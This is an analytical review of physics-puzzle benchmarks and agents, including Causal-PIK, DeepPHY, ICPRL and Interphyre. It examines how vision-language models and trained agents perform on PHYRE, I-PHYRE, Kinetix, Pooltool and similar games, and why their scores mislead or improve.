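Causal-PIK, an agent that Parés-Morlans and colleagues introduced in 2025, both learns from failed attempts and uses a learned forward model. It relies on Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding a good option in few trials. After each trial, the method uses the results so far to re-estimate how well each untried option would do and how uncertain each estimate is. It then tries an option with a high estimate, high uncertainty or both.

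The method draws conclusions about untried options using a kernel, a function that sets how much the result of one option counts as evidence about another. A standard kernel treats two actions as similar if they are close together, such as placing two balls of the same size a few pixels apart. This can be misleading in a physics puzzle. Two balls that land just left and just right of a see-saw's pivot tip it in opposite directions, even though they are close together. Two balls dropped on the same side from different heights may have much the same effect.

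Causal-PIK's kernel compares predicted effects instead. A forward model with the design of Qi and colleagues predicts the next 20 time steps for each action. The kernel finds the moment when the added object first touches a movable one, and measures how each movable object's position changes per step just after that. Call this change u for one action and v for another, with lengths |u| and |v| and an angle θ between them. For each movable object, the kernel computes

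r = cos θ / (1 + | |u| − |v| |), or 0 if this is negative

It then averages r over all movable objects. If the average is R, the similarity of the two actions is

similarity = R × exp(R − 1)

Suppose a scene has one movable ball, and the first action sends it to the right at 2 units per step. Four other actions would compare with it like this:

| Predicted effect of the other action | r | Similarity |
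|---|---|---|
| Right, 2 units per step | 1 | 1 |
| Right, 1.5 units per step | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 60 degrees away from right, 2 units per step | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Left, 2 units per step | 0 | 0 |

If the first action brings the ball close to the goal, the agent rates every action with a similar predicted push as more likely to succeed, even one that starts somewhere else. The result doesn't change its ratings of actions that push the ball to the left.

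This function is a valid kernel only if the table of similarities for any set of actions has no negative eigenvalues. Parés-Morlans and colleagues argue that it is valid because the similarities are symmetric and never negative, but a table with those properties can still have negative eigenvalues. The method nevertheless works in their experiments.

The agent also runs simulations that do not count as attempts. Before its first move, it tries nine placements in a noisy physics simulator. Before each move, it draws 500 candidate actions, uses the Bayesian method to pick the five most promising, simulates those five, and takes the one with the best expected result. By its tenth attempt, it may have simulated 59 placements. The model of Allen and colleagues has a similar advantage, but the PHYRE agents of Girdhar and colleagues and of Qi and colleagues use only learned predictions during the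 test.

### What Causal-PIK's scores mean

The scores below are AUCCESS, and those for PHYRE are across templates.

| | Virtual Tools, 10 attempts | PHYRE, 100 attempts | PHYRE, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-PIK | 65 | 41.6 | 24.8 |
| Same method with a standard kernel | 42 | 27.7 | – |
| Sample, Simulate, Update | 58 | – | – |
| Region proposal interaction network | – | 42.2 | – |
| People | 53 | – | 36.6 |

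On Virtual Tools, Causal-PIK scores higher than both people and the earlier model. But its forward model trained on ten variations of each test puzzle, with different sizes and positions, so this result is closer to PHYRE's within-template test than to a test on new puzzles. The three scores also have spreads of 23 to 27 points, so a lead of seven points is not decisive. The earlier model still matches human play more closely. Across puzzles, its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with people's, compared with 0.63 for Causal-PIK, which solves several puzzles that people find very hard.

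Causal-PIK and the region proposal interaction network score about the same on PHYRE, but their test conditions differ too much for the scores to show which agent is better. Causal-PIK can choose any of about 2.5 million actions, while the network ranks a preset list of 10,000. Parés-Morlans and colleagues argue that the short list makes the problem much easier because it still contains a solution to every puzzle. That is a fair point, but Causal-PIK considers only 500 candidates before each attempt and can check the best of them in a simulator.

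Parés-Morlans and colleagues also write that Causal-PIK scores higher than people on PHYRE unless it is limited to ten attempts. But people had only ten attempts too, and they score 12 points higher than Causal-PIK when it has the same limit.

The comparison between kernels is more informative. The same Bayesian method scored 14 points lower on PHYRE with the standard kernel. A learned forward model can therefore help on new templates, at least when the agent uses it to decide which actions resemble each other. Judging similarity tolerates more prediction error than the earlier agents' task of predicting whether a particular ball would succeed.

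### Why better predictions gained so little

The forward model in Causal-PIK is quite inaccurate on new templates, with an average error of 19.3 in the predicted positions of objects. When Parés-Morlans and colleagues trained it on puzzles from the test templates, the error fell to 3.56, but the agent's score rose only from 41.6 to 45. They present this as a strength, because the method tolerates bad predictions. It also means that something other than the accuracy of these predictions keeps the score low.

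One likely reason is that the forward model predicts only 20 steps ahead, which usually covers just one of the about seven collisions that a typical PHYRE solution needs. However well the model predicts that collision, the kernel contains no information about the later ones. By contrast, the true frames that raised scores to about 95 in Li and colleagues' experiments covered seven seconds.

The kernel may also gain little from extra precision. It requires only an object's approximate direction and speed, and a forward model that places a ball several pixels off can still get those right. The noisy simulations probably make up for some of the remaining errors, since the agent uses them to test the best candidates before committing to one.

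The search for candidate actions also limits these agents. On the hardest puzzles, about one random placement in 10,000 works, so 500 random candidates have about a 5% chance of including a solution. If none of them works, the attempt fails even with a perfect forward model, though the agent gets a new set of candidates for its next attempt.

Qi and colleagues' agent uses the same forward model design as Causal-PIK, also trained on the test templates, but scores 85.2 within templates, 40 points more than Causal-PIK with its improved predictions. Unlike Causal-PIK, it has a classifier trained on many labelled successes and failures in each template. Much of its high score may therefore come from recognising successful balls in familiar templates, and less from predicting motion well. This is only a plausible reading, because the agents also differ in other ways, including the list of permitted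 balls.

### A forward model that answers in words

A more recent agent predicts outcomes in words instead of frames. In *ICPRL*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2026) built this agent from two copies of a small vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. One copy learned to propose actions and adjust them after failures. The other learned to act as a forward model, which takes a scene and an action, describes the likely chain reaction and estimates the chance of success. The agent generates 32 proposals and uses these estimates to choose among them. It also gets estimates for slightly shifted versions of a proposal, so that it can favour actions that would still work if the aim were a little off.

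Both copies of the agent trained on PHYRE and on I-PHYRE, the game in which timing matters. On PHYRE puzzles kept out of training, the agent solved 43.2% within ten attempts without the forward model and 45.6% with it. On the first attempt, the forward model made almost no difference (14.6% against 14.9%). These results are not comparable with AUCCESS scores, because they are plain success rates and the agent chose from a coarse grid of 64 positions and eight sizes.

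The gain is small, but part of it seems to come from learning about motion. Using a version of the agent trained only on PHYRE, Xu and colleagues compared two forward models, one trained with five frames of what happened after each action and one trained without them. The agent solved 40.0% of the puzzles with no forward model, 41.8% with the model trained without the frames, and 43.7% with the model trained with them.

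They also tested the agent on four games that neither copy had trained on. Adding the forward model raised the success rate from 69% to 71% in a pool game, from 45.6% to 47.1% in Angry Birds and from 17.1% to 21.2% in Cut the Rope, where the player cuts ropes to deliver a piece of candy. In Kinetix, which requires fine control of motors and thrusters, the rate fell from 19.2% to 19.0%.

General-purpose models without this training were poor at predicting the outcomes of actions. OpenAI's o3 solved 30.8% of PHYRE puzzles within ten attempts when it chose actions by itself, but only 25.6% when a second copy of o3 predicted the outcomes of its proposals. In the same test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 22.1% to 12.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 from 10.6% to 7.4%. In each case, the model's predictions steered it away from actions that would have worked. All three models date from 2025,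 and newer ones have since replaced them.

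## DeepPHY: vision-language models play physics games

The agents built for PHYRE trained on its puzzles before their tests, whereas *DeepPHY* tests general-purpose vision-language models zero-shot, meaning without training on the games or seeing solved examples. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and several universities released it in August 2025 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. The paper gives the number of models as 17, but its tables list 16, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, plus an agent that chooses at random. All 16 were available by mid-2025 and newer models have since replaced them, so the scores don't show how current models perform.

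### Six games and two prompts

DeepPHY has six games. In PHYRE, the model places one ball. In I-PHYRE, it removes grey blocks at chosen moments so that every red ball falls out of the scene. In Kinetix, it runs motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding anything red. In Pooltool, a realistic billiards simulator, it has to pot the 9-ball by hitting the lowest-numbered ball on the table. The other two, Angry Birds and Cut the Rope, are commercial mobile games.

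| Game | What the model chooses | Number of tests | Attempts or steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Position and size of a ball | 1,000 | 10 |
| I-PHYRE | Which blocks to remove, and when | 40 | 10 |
| Kinetix | Setting of each motor and thruster | 74 | 16 |
| Pooltool | Speed and spin of the shot | 100 | 15 |
| Angry Birds | Angle and power of the slingshot | 34 | One per bird |
| Cut the Rope | Which ropes to cut and props to use, and when | 88 | 10 |

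In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, the model submits a complete plan before anything moves. In the other four, it acts, looks at the result and acts again.

DeepPHY simplifies both the images and the actions so that it tests physical reasoning more than visual perception or precise control. It puts numbered labels on blocks, motors and ropes' anchor points, and shows the pool table from above. In most of the games, the model picks from a short list of options, because models of the time were unreliable at writing exact coordinates.

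A test without this help suggests that the concern was justified. In *Do Vision-Language-Models show human-like logical problem-solving capability…?*, Triebel, Menner and Helfenstein (2026) had five models use a mouse to play The Incredible Machine 2, a 1990s game about building chain reactions. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified objects best but gave coarsely rounded positions. None of the five solved a complete puzzle, although the researchers had chosen puzzles that did not require trial and error.

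DeepPHY uses two prompts. With the first, the model receives the rules, the current image and its earlier failures, and has to give only an action. With the second, it also has to predict how that action will change the scene. The scores below come from the action-only prompt unless otherwise noted.

### PHYRE with 125 possible moves

In the original PHYRE, a player can place the ball almost anywhere. *DeepPHY* divides the scene into a grid of 25 cells and offers five ball sizes, for 125 possible moves. The ball always goes in the centre of the chosen cell. After a failure, the model receives a list of its earlier choices, an image from each failed run and an instruction not to repeat a move. Because none of the models trains on the puzzles, *DeepPHY* combines PHYRE's within-template and cross-template test puzzles into one set of 1,000.

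| Puzzles solved (%) | First attempt | Within ten attempts | Within ten, with a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.1 | 7.6 | – |
| o3 | 2.9 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.5 | 16.4 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| o4-mini | 0.9 | 7.5 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.1 | 7.2 | 13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12.9 |

Within ten attempts, OpenAI's o3 solved three times as many puzzles as random choice did. Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini did no better than random, and Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse. But Sonnet's score rose fivefold when the prompt also required a prediction. A weak grasp of physics cannot explain a jump that large, so part of its low score probably came from how it handled the original prompt.

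The researchers conclude that the models learn little from failed attempts. The results for o3 partly support this. It solved 2.9% of the puzzles on the first attempt and another 4.0% on the second, so seeing one failure may have helped. After that, each attempt added less, and the tenth added 1.5%. Some decline is inevitable because the easier puzzles drop out once solved. But ten independent guesses at every puzzle, each with a 2.9% chance of success, would have solved about 25% of them, slightly more than o3 did.

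### How many puzzles the grid can solve

A model can fail a puzzle on this grid because it chose a bad move or because none of the 125 moves works. Neighbouring positions are about 51 pixels apart in a scene 256 pixels wide. PHYRE's designers guaranteed only that each puzzle has a solution that survives a shift of half a pixel, so many solutions must fall between the grid's positions. The DeepPHY paper does not state how many of the 1,000 puzzles can be solved with one of the 125 moves.

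The researchers also counted the puzzles that each model solved at least once in five runs of up to ten attempts. For o3 the figure was 33.5%, so at least that share of the puzzles has a solution on the grid.

The random agent gives an upper limit. Suppose every puzzle had at least one working move. An agent choosing evenly among 125 moves would miss a single working move on all 50 attempts with probability

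(124/125)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.67

and would therefore solve at least 33% of the puzzles. The random agent solved only 22.7%. Dividing 22.7 by 33 gives about 0.69, so no more than roughly 70% of the puzzles can have a solution on the grid.

The highest possible score is therefore between 34% and 70%, so o3's 23.1% in a single run is between about a third and two thirds of what was possible. The result is weak either way, but not as weak as the headline figure suggests.

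Xu and colleagues later used a finer grid, on which o3 solved 30.8% of the puzzles and random choice solved 10.8%. The puzzles also differed, so the finer grid may explain only part of the increase.

### I-PHYRE and the random baseline

The I-PHYRE scores look far better. Within ten attempts, o3 solved 81.7% of the games, o4-mini 75.0% and Claude Opus 4 71.7%. *DeepPHY* takes this as evidence that leading models can plan a sequence of events and reason about causes.

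But random choice solved 62.5% of the games, and only five of the 16 models beat it. Across three runs, the random agent solved 82.5% of the games at least once, against 87.5% for o3. The random agent probably does well because the games offer few choices. One example in the paper has only four removable blocks, so removing blocks at random may well solve it.

The first attempt gives a clearer comparison because there are fewer chances to succeed by luck. On that attempt, o3 solved 39.2% of the games and random choice solved 20.5%, so o3 had some ability to predict what would happen. Within five attempts, o3 solved 75.0%, fairly close to the more than 80% that people solved in five attempts in the original I-PHYRE study, although the labelled images and having to plan everything in advance made the model's task different.

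Some models scored below a random agent because they stopped finding new plans, while the random agent kept trying different ones. Alibaba's small Qwen-7B model solved 20% of the games within two attempts and none of the remaining games in the next eight.

### A perfect score from one repeated shot

GPT-4o-mini potted the 9-ball in all 100 Pooltool trials. But it solved only 9.9% of the PHYRE puzzles, and o3 scored only 25.7% in Pooltool, so the researchers examined GPT-4o-mini's shots. It had chosen medium speed and top spin every time. The simulator automatically aimed each shot at the lowest-numbered ball, and the 9-ball went in after about eight identical shots.

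The researchers set the models to answer with almost no randomness, and the simulator always gives the same result for the same shot. For this reason they call the 100% misleading, and the results overview in the conference version of *DeepPHY* gives 72.5% as the best score instead. They also report that the models generally hit the ball hard and straight with little spin, although GPT-4o-mini's repeated shot was only of medium speed.

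One fixed shot would probably not have succeeded in all 100 trials, after about the same number of turns, if each trial had started from a different arrangement of balls. Another small model that gave fixed answers scored exactly 50% with one prompt and exactly 100% with the other. The trials therefore probably contained very few distinct starting positions, so they provide much less evidence than 100 different positions would.

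Random choice succeeded in 48% of the trials, so a moderately high score in Pooltool also means little. A benchmark can detect this problem by varying the starting positions and by testing an agent that always plays the same move. PHYRE made a similar check by measuring how many puzzles in a template a single move could solve.

### Timing and order in Angry Birds and Cut the Rope

People did clearly better than the models in the two mobile games.

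| | Random choice | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds, levels won | 17.6% | 41.2% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.7% |
| Cut the Rope, levels won | 11.4% | 26.1% (Claude Opus 4) | 41.4% |
| Cut the Rope, stars collected | 14 | 33 (Claude Opus 4) | 91.6 |

*DeepPHY* notes that its human scores are only a rough guide. Two of the paper's co-authors played Angry Birds and five people hired online played Cut the Rope, and none of them were experts.

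In Angry Birds, the models sometimes hit a pig in the open. They had more trouble with pigs inside a structure, where a good player looks for the one block whose removal will bring the tower down. They also planned poorly across several birds, because each impact changes the structure the next bird will hit.

In Cut the Rope, most failures came from acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The candy swings on its rope like a pendulum, so where it flies depends on when the rope is cut. The models often cut the rope before the candy had gained enough momentum. Others waited too long and missed the right moment. Even when they won a level, they rarely played it well. Each level has three stars to collect, and people averaged 2.5 per completed level, compared with 1.9 for o3 and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.

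The researchers attribute these errors to weak reasoning about motion over time, since the labels mark every object the models can act on. But the labels mark the pins that hold the ropes, not where each rope leads. When the researchers asked two of the best models to describe the ropes in one level, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three instead of four and corrected itself only after a hint. o3 counted four but connected them to the wrong points, even after the same hint. A model that misreads the ropes may cut the wrong one even if it understands pendulums, so these scores don't separate errors of perception from errors of prediction.

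### Why asking for a prediction did not help

The second prompt was meant to make the models think about consequences before acting. It lowered the ten-attempt score of 12 of the 16 models in PHYRE and the score of 13 in I-PHYRE. Claude Opus 4 fell from 71.7% to 51.3% in I-PHYRE, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 68% to 43% in Pooltool. Some scores rose, including Claude Sonnet 4's in PHYRE and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in I-PHYRE, which went from 58.3% to 67.5%.

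An example from Kinetix shows what can go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 had to move a jointed robot arm towards a green object by choosing six numbers at each step, one for each motor and thruster. On the first step, it predicted that the base would turn clockwise and the joints would straighten, extending the arm towards the object. On the fifth step, it still predicted that the arm would extend and move closer, and it sent the same six numbers. On the twelfth step, it made much the same prediction and changed only the last number.

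Its predictions described what had to happen for the arm to reach the object. They did not change as the arm moved, and they had little apparent connection to what those six commands would do. *DeepPHY* concludes that the models can describe a desired outcome but cannot turn the description into the right controls. It also suggests that having to write a prediction may distract a model from a task already at the limit of its ability.

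The prompt's design is another possible explanation. The PHYRE agents with forward models predicted the outcomes of many candidate actions and then chose among them. Here the model writes one prediction for one action, and even an accurate prediction is of little use if the model does not reconsider the action in light of it. But comparing candidates is not enough without accurate predictions, since o3's PHYRE score also fell when a second copy of o3 judged its proposals.

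In another Kinetix example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that its first action would move an object up and to the right, towards the target. It then repeated the action without allowing for the object's new position or speed, and the object hit an obstacle.

Kinetix levels come in three sizes, and larger ones require the model to coordinate more parts. With labelled images, o3 solved 63% of the small levels, against 35% for random choice. Both solved 40% of the medium levels, and on the large ones o3 solved 10% and random choice 7%, so whatever o3 understood about a single motor did not extend to several motors working together.

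### What training on two of the games achieved

In March 2026 the same group published ICPRL, the agent described earlier, in which one model proposes actions and an outcome model evaluates them. Xu and colleagues started from Qwen-7B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial models, and trained it only on PHYRE and I-PHYRE.

| Success rate (%) | Random choice | Qwen-7B before training | After training, with the outcome model | Best of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
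|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | 10.8 | 10.1 | 45.6 | 30.8 |
| I-PHYRE | 53.3 | 32.4 | 93.3 | 86.7 |
| Kinetix | 21.4 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 26.9 |
| Pooltool | 48.0 | 26.5 | 71.0 | 68.0 |
| Angry Birds | 17.6 | 20.6 | 47.1 | 35.3 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.4 | 9.1 | 21.2 | 26.1 |

The PHYRE and I-PHYRE figures come from puzzles kept out of training, and the commercial models played the same puzzles. On PHYRE, a small model scored well above the 2025 scores after training, so those scores did not reflect a fixed limit of vision-language models.

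Training also improved how the model used its failures. Xu and colleagues trained one version of the 7B model on PHYRE solutions that worked at the first attempt, and another on records of solutions reached after several failures. The first version solved 13.2% of new puzzles on its first attempt and 29.1% within ten. The second solved only 3.7% on its first attempt but 36.1% within ten. Both versions were trained on the same number of examples, so the difference probably comes from the examples of earlier players recovering from mistakes.

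Xu and colleagues also argue that their system acquired physical intuition that carries over to new games. The evidence is mixed. The strongest support comes from Angry Birds, where the trained system won more than twice as many levels as the untrained model and more than any model in the original DeepPHY test, though it still scored well below humans. In Kinetix it remained worse than random, and in Cut the Rope it still scored below Claude Opus 4. The Pooltool gain is hard to interpret because of that test's weaknesses.

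Training on only one of the two games is a more direct check. A version of the proposing model trained only on PHYRE solved 28.9% of the I-PHYRE games, slightly fewer than before training. A version trained only on I-PHYRE solved 8.3% of the PHYRE puzzles, below both random choice and its score before training. Both games involve gravity and collisions among balls and blocks in two dimensions, so practice in one should have helped in the other if training had mainly taught the model how objects move. Much of what it learned was probably specific to each game, such as which moves tend to work and how to write them down.

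### Newer models in related tests

Xu and colleagues repeated the test only with models from 2025. Other tests of more recent models give some evidence about whether models recover from failed actions, but they do not show how those newer models would do at DeepPHY's games.

*WorldLeague* (November 2026) has vision-language models send commands such as "grasp" to robots. When a robot stopped before finishing a command, it completed the next command from Anthropic's Fable 62% of the time, and at least one of the next three 91% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's Astra were 59% and 92%. The models usually got the robot working again, though a completed command was not necessarily a good one. The original problem also came back in more than half of these cases.

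In *PhysMent*, published in September 2026, models use software tools to work on simulated physics scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 66.7% as the limit on rounds increased to 20, while GPT-5.5 peaked at 51.4% with a limit of five. Most models scored below 40% on the hardest scenes, which involved only one physical concept but required precise use of the tools over several steps.

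## Interphyre: what changes when a model may experiment

DeepPHY's scores don't show whether a model misread the picture or predicted the motion badly. One way to find out is to give the model the scene as text. *Knowing Is Not Seeing. Limits of Physical Problem Solving in VLMs* (2026) reports such a test, in which people and vision-language models played the same 28 levels of a puzzle game designed for people, with the same number of attempts. On average, people passed 61% of the levels within four attempts. The best model without a text version of the scene solved 9 levels (32%). Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 23 (82%) when it also received the scene in JSON, a structured text format.

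A difference of 14 levels out of 28 is too large to be luck, so much of the models' trouble lay in reading the scene from the image. Other tests have also found weaknesses in perception. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% on basic visual tasks, against 94.1% for adults. *Seeing Without Understanding* finds that when vision-language models misread a game board, they tend to shift neighbouring pieces in the same direction. Such an error would ruin a physics puzzle, where a ball slightly to one side may miss its target.

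But the text may do more than replace eyesight. It gives a model exact coordinates, which a person playing the game doesn't have. The model can use them to calculate from known laws, which these models already do well in physics exams. The 23 levels therefore show that Gemini 3 Pro could solve the puzzles once it had the coordinates, but not that it has the quick expectations people use. Exact coordinates aren't always enough either, as another set of puzzles shows.

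### Exact positions and a simulator to try things in

Interphyre is a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues built on PHYRE. In the tests described here, the model gets a text description instead of a picture, with the exact position and size of every object in a box 10 units wide. As in PHYRE, the model places a red ball, and two particular objects must then touch for three seconds. The benchmark has 25 levels, each a family of puzzles like a PHYRE template. Every level has 10,000 layouts, and the researchers' search program found at least one working placement for each layout.

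The model can also use tools. One places the ball, runs the full simulation and returns success or failure along with every object's final position. Another stops the run at a chosen moment so the model can check where things are. A contact log lists up to 20 collisions in order. Some levels have extra tools. On the Catapult level, for example, one traces the green ball's path at half-second intervals and another finds the first object the red ball will hit.

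The model has 25 turns per puzzle and can call one tool per turn. A successful full simulation solves the puzzle, and a failed one only uses up a turn. The model can therefore make about 24 full trials on a single puzzle, using the true simulator, which PHYRE does not allow inside the agent.

Some of the tools solve part of the problem for the model. On the Down to Earth level, where the green ball has to get past a platform to the ground, a tool measures the gap on each side of the platform and recommends a side. The Catapult tools make no such recommendation.

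### Lessons carried from puzzle to puzzle

With tools alone, the model starts every puzzle from scratch. Chandra and colleagues' method, HExA (short for Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents), adds a written store of lessons:

1. The model plays five practice puzzles from one level, using the tools but no lessons.
2. A language model reads the transcripts, compares the successes with the failures and writes short lessons. Some state what to do and when. Others describe a common mistake, its cause and how to correct it.
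3. The model plays three new puzzles with the best lessons in its prompt. The language model then adds, merges, rewrites or deletes lessons in light of the results. This step happens 17 times, which makes 51 puzzles.
4. The researchers freeze the store and test the model on 50 new puzzles from the same level.

The model's parameters never change. The store of lessons has a fixed maximum size, and lessons from quick successes get higher scores. Removing the scores lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on Catapult practice puzzles from 78% to 51%.

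Since the practice puzzles come from the same level as the test puzzles, this procedure resembles PHYRE's within-template test.

### Results on two hard levels

On the Catapult level, the green ball sits at one end of a bar balanced like a see-saw, and the model has to launch it into a basket that holds a blue ball. On Pass the Parcel, an upside-down basket covers the green ball. The model has to knock the basket off its platform so that the green ball drops onto a blue ball in another basket below.

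| Puzzles solved (%) | No tools | Tools only | Tools and lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Catapult | 0 | 92 | 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Pass the Parcel | 6 | 56 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Catapult | 0 | 11 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pass the Parcel | 0 | 20 | 96 |

In the no-tools condition, the model reads the description and commits to one placement. It sees no image, so misreading one cannot explain these failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still solved none of the 50 Catapult puzzles at a high reasoning setting, and on 13 of them it used up its allowance of text before choosing a placement.

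The zeros are nevertheless a harsh measure, because the description gives positions and sizes but not friction, bounciness or gravity, so even a perfect calculation could not settle a close case. Changing only the gravity, the friction or the bounciness made a working Catapult placement fail, with the green ball missing in a different way each time. The tools also give the model many more attempts, so the jump from the first column to the second reflects both better information and extra tries.

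With tools, Astra solved 46 of the 50 Catapult puzzles, so Chandra and colleagues' claim that leading models, including Astra, fail in these settings is true only without tools. The lessons helped Astra solve only four more puzzles but cut its average from 14.9 turns to 6.3. Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, depended much more on the lessons.

A stronger model did not always finish ahead. On the Pass the Parcel level, Astra did far better than Sonnet when both had tools alone, but scored 20 points lower when both had lessons. Astra's success rate during practice levelled off at around 70% there, so its store may have lacked a lesson that Sonnet's contained.

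### One catapult puzzle

Interphyre includes both of Sonnet's attempts at one Catapult puzzle. The blue ball lies in its basket at a horizontal position of 3.50, and the green ball starts far to the left, at −3.06.

With tools only, Sonnet had found the right approach by its second turn, which was to drop something on the right end of the bar. But it never used a ball with a radius above 1.0, and the green ball ended up on the left every time. Sonnet then abandoned the catapult, tried to knock the blue ball out of its basket, and ran out of turns without a solution.

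With lessons, it started from the store's standard opening for this level, a ball with the maximum radius of 2.0, just right of the pivot. It then changed only the height of the drop:

| Height of the red ball | Where the green ball came to rest (target 3.50) |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | 4.78 |
| 0.00 | −0.92 |
| −0.25 | 3.29 |

In the first trial, Sonnet raised the ball by half a unit to shorten the throw, but this moved the green ball's landing point by 5.7 units, to the other side of the box's centre. One of the lessons is that if a small change moves the landing point by more than 1.5 units, the model should stop nudging and try the midpoint between the two placements. The midpoint brought the green ball to 3.29, close enough to rest against the blue ball, and the full simulation succeeded on the sixth turn.

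Small steps would have been much slower. Raising the ball from −0.50 to −0.25 by 0.01 at a time would take 25 trials, the whole budget. Sonnet failed in this way in a published attempt at a Pass the Parcel puzzle, where its prompt contained two transcripts of earlier attempts instead of lessons. It spent its last nine turns varying the ball's radius between 0.55 and 0.60 while keeping it in nearly the same place, and the green ball kept getting stuck on the rim of the lower basket. With lessons, Sonnet solved the same puzzle in five turns. Its first shot barely moved the upper basket, which according to one lesson meant a bad angle, not too little force, so it lowered the ball.

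Repeatedly halving the interval closes in on the target if the landing point changes smoothly between an overshoot and an undershoot, but if the landing point jumps, halving may close in on the jump instead. In another Catapult puzzle, halving led to heights of 0.34 and 0.35, on opposite sides of such a jump. The model tried 0.34, which happened to work.

### Why a tiny change can alter the outcome

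In the second catapult trial, the green ball probably hit a fixed black ball that hangs near the top of the box. The traced paths show the green ball rising steeply towards the black ball, losing almost all its sideways speed and dropping nearly straight down. In the first and third trials, it passed well clear of the black ball. A slightly different launch thus determined whether the balls collided, which is why the landing point jumped instead of shifting gradually.

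Even when the same collisions happen, they can magnify an error. Suppose a ball of radius r bounces off a fixed ball of radius R, and its path is off by a small sideways distance d. The line joining the two centres at impact then tilts by about d / (R + r), measured in radians. The bounce doubles this tilt, as turning a mirror does to a beam of light. After the ball has travelled a further distance L, it is off by roughly

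new error = 2 × L × d / (R + r)

If a bounce is nearly head-on and perfectly elastic, and the ball then follows a straight path, the error is multiplied by twice the distance travelled divided by the sum of the two balls' radii. The green ball has a radius of 0.2 and the black ball 0.4, so if the ball travels 3 units between bounces, each bounce multiplies the error by 2 × 3 / 0.6 = 10. An initial error of 0.01 becomes 0.1 after one bounce, 1 after two and 10 after three, which is the full width of the box.

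Not every contact amplifies error this much. A ball that lands on flat ground keeps roughly the same error, and a basket removes much of it by catching balls from a range of paths. But two or three sensitive contacts in a chain are enough to make a prediction that looks right get the outcome wrong. This may be why the predictions of Girdhar and colleagues' forward model did not help on new PHYRE templates, even though they looked realistic.

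The details that matter also depend on the solution. Chandra and colleagues compared two Catapult puzzles by pausing each successful run and changing one thing. In the first, the green ball reaches the basket by bouncing off the black ball, so removing the black ball ruins the solution but shrinking the red ball does not. In the second, the green ball flies straight in, and the solution still works without the black ball but fails if the red ball is shrunk. A rule such as "watch the black ball" would therefore help in the first puzzle and mislead in the second, even though both belong to the same level.

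### Taking the feedback away

Lessons might help because they contain the answer or because they help the model experiment well. To separate these effects, the researchers gave Sonnet its finished store of lessons and restricted what it could learn during the test.

| Puzzles solved with lessons (%) | Catapult | Pass the Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| One placement, no feedback | 16 | 22 |
| 24 turns to think, then one placement | 42 | 48 |
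| Up to 25 placements, told only success or failure | 90 | 90 |
| All tools | 86 | 96 |

Each figure comes from a single run on 50 puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little. Even without feedback, the lessons raised Sonnet's score from 0% to more than 40%, provided it had time to think. That is well above the 11% and 20% it scored with all the tools but no lessons.

Chandra and colleagues argue that the lessons supply physical understanding that transfers. They reason that the model cannot be recalling old placements, since every test layout is new. This is partly convincing. Some lessons describe mechanisms, such as which way the bar turns when something lands to the right of the pivot. Others are closer to a recipe, with a specific starting position and radius that suit the design shared by the level's layouts.

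The most surprising result is in the third row, where a model told only whether each placement worked did about as well as one given traced paths and contact logs. It needed an average of 8.0 placements on Catapult and 5.1 on Pass the Parcel. Once the model has good lessons, the detailed measurements seem to add little. But the comparison lacks a model with the same 25 placements and no lessons, so it does not show how much of the 90% comes from having more tries.

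### Easier levels, smaller models and borrowed lessons

The other levels tested without tools show a wide range of difficulty. These are Sonnet's scores with a single placement, next to those of an agent that places the ball at random:

| Level | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | Random (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | 68 | 8 |
| Falling in Place | 33 | 1 |
| Basket Case | 19 | 4 |
| Two Body | 14 | 4 |
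| Tipping Point | 0 | 3 |
| Cliffhanger | 0 | 0 |

On the first four, Sonnet clearly predicted some of the motion before seeing it. Down to Earth requires little more than a sideways knock in the right direction, and Sonnet managed this two times out of three. In Cliffhanger, the model has to topple an upright bar off a platform, and every model tested scored zero. Models without tools therefore fail on more levels than Catapult and Pass the Parcel, which Chandra and colleagues call the two hardest.

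Lessons also helped much smaller models on the easier levels. When lessons were added to tools, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, improved from 63% to 83% on Down to Earth and from 12% to 50% on Two Body. The 3-billion-parameter version improved from 8% to 23% and from 7% to 12% on the same two levels.

Ordinary training eventually did better than lessons. The researchers trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters according to whether it succeeds. After one pass through 50 practice puzzles, it scored slightly below the version with lessons, but after five passes it solved all the new Down to Earth puzzles. On Two Body, it peaked at 56% without lessons but reached 100% when trained with them in its prompt. So even a very small model can master a level of this kind with enough practice on it.

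Lessons partly carried over to a different level. The researchers had a language model combine Sonnet's lessons from Down to Earth, Two Body and Pass the Parcel and rewrite them for Catapult, using only a written description of the new level. With these lessons and the tools, Sonnet solved 44% of the Catapult puzzles, compared with 11% without lessons and 83% with lessons from Catapult itself. In one rewritten lesson, advice about which side of a ball to hit became advice about which side of the pivot to hit.

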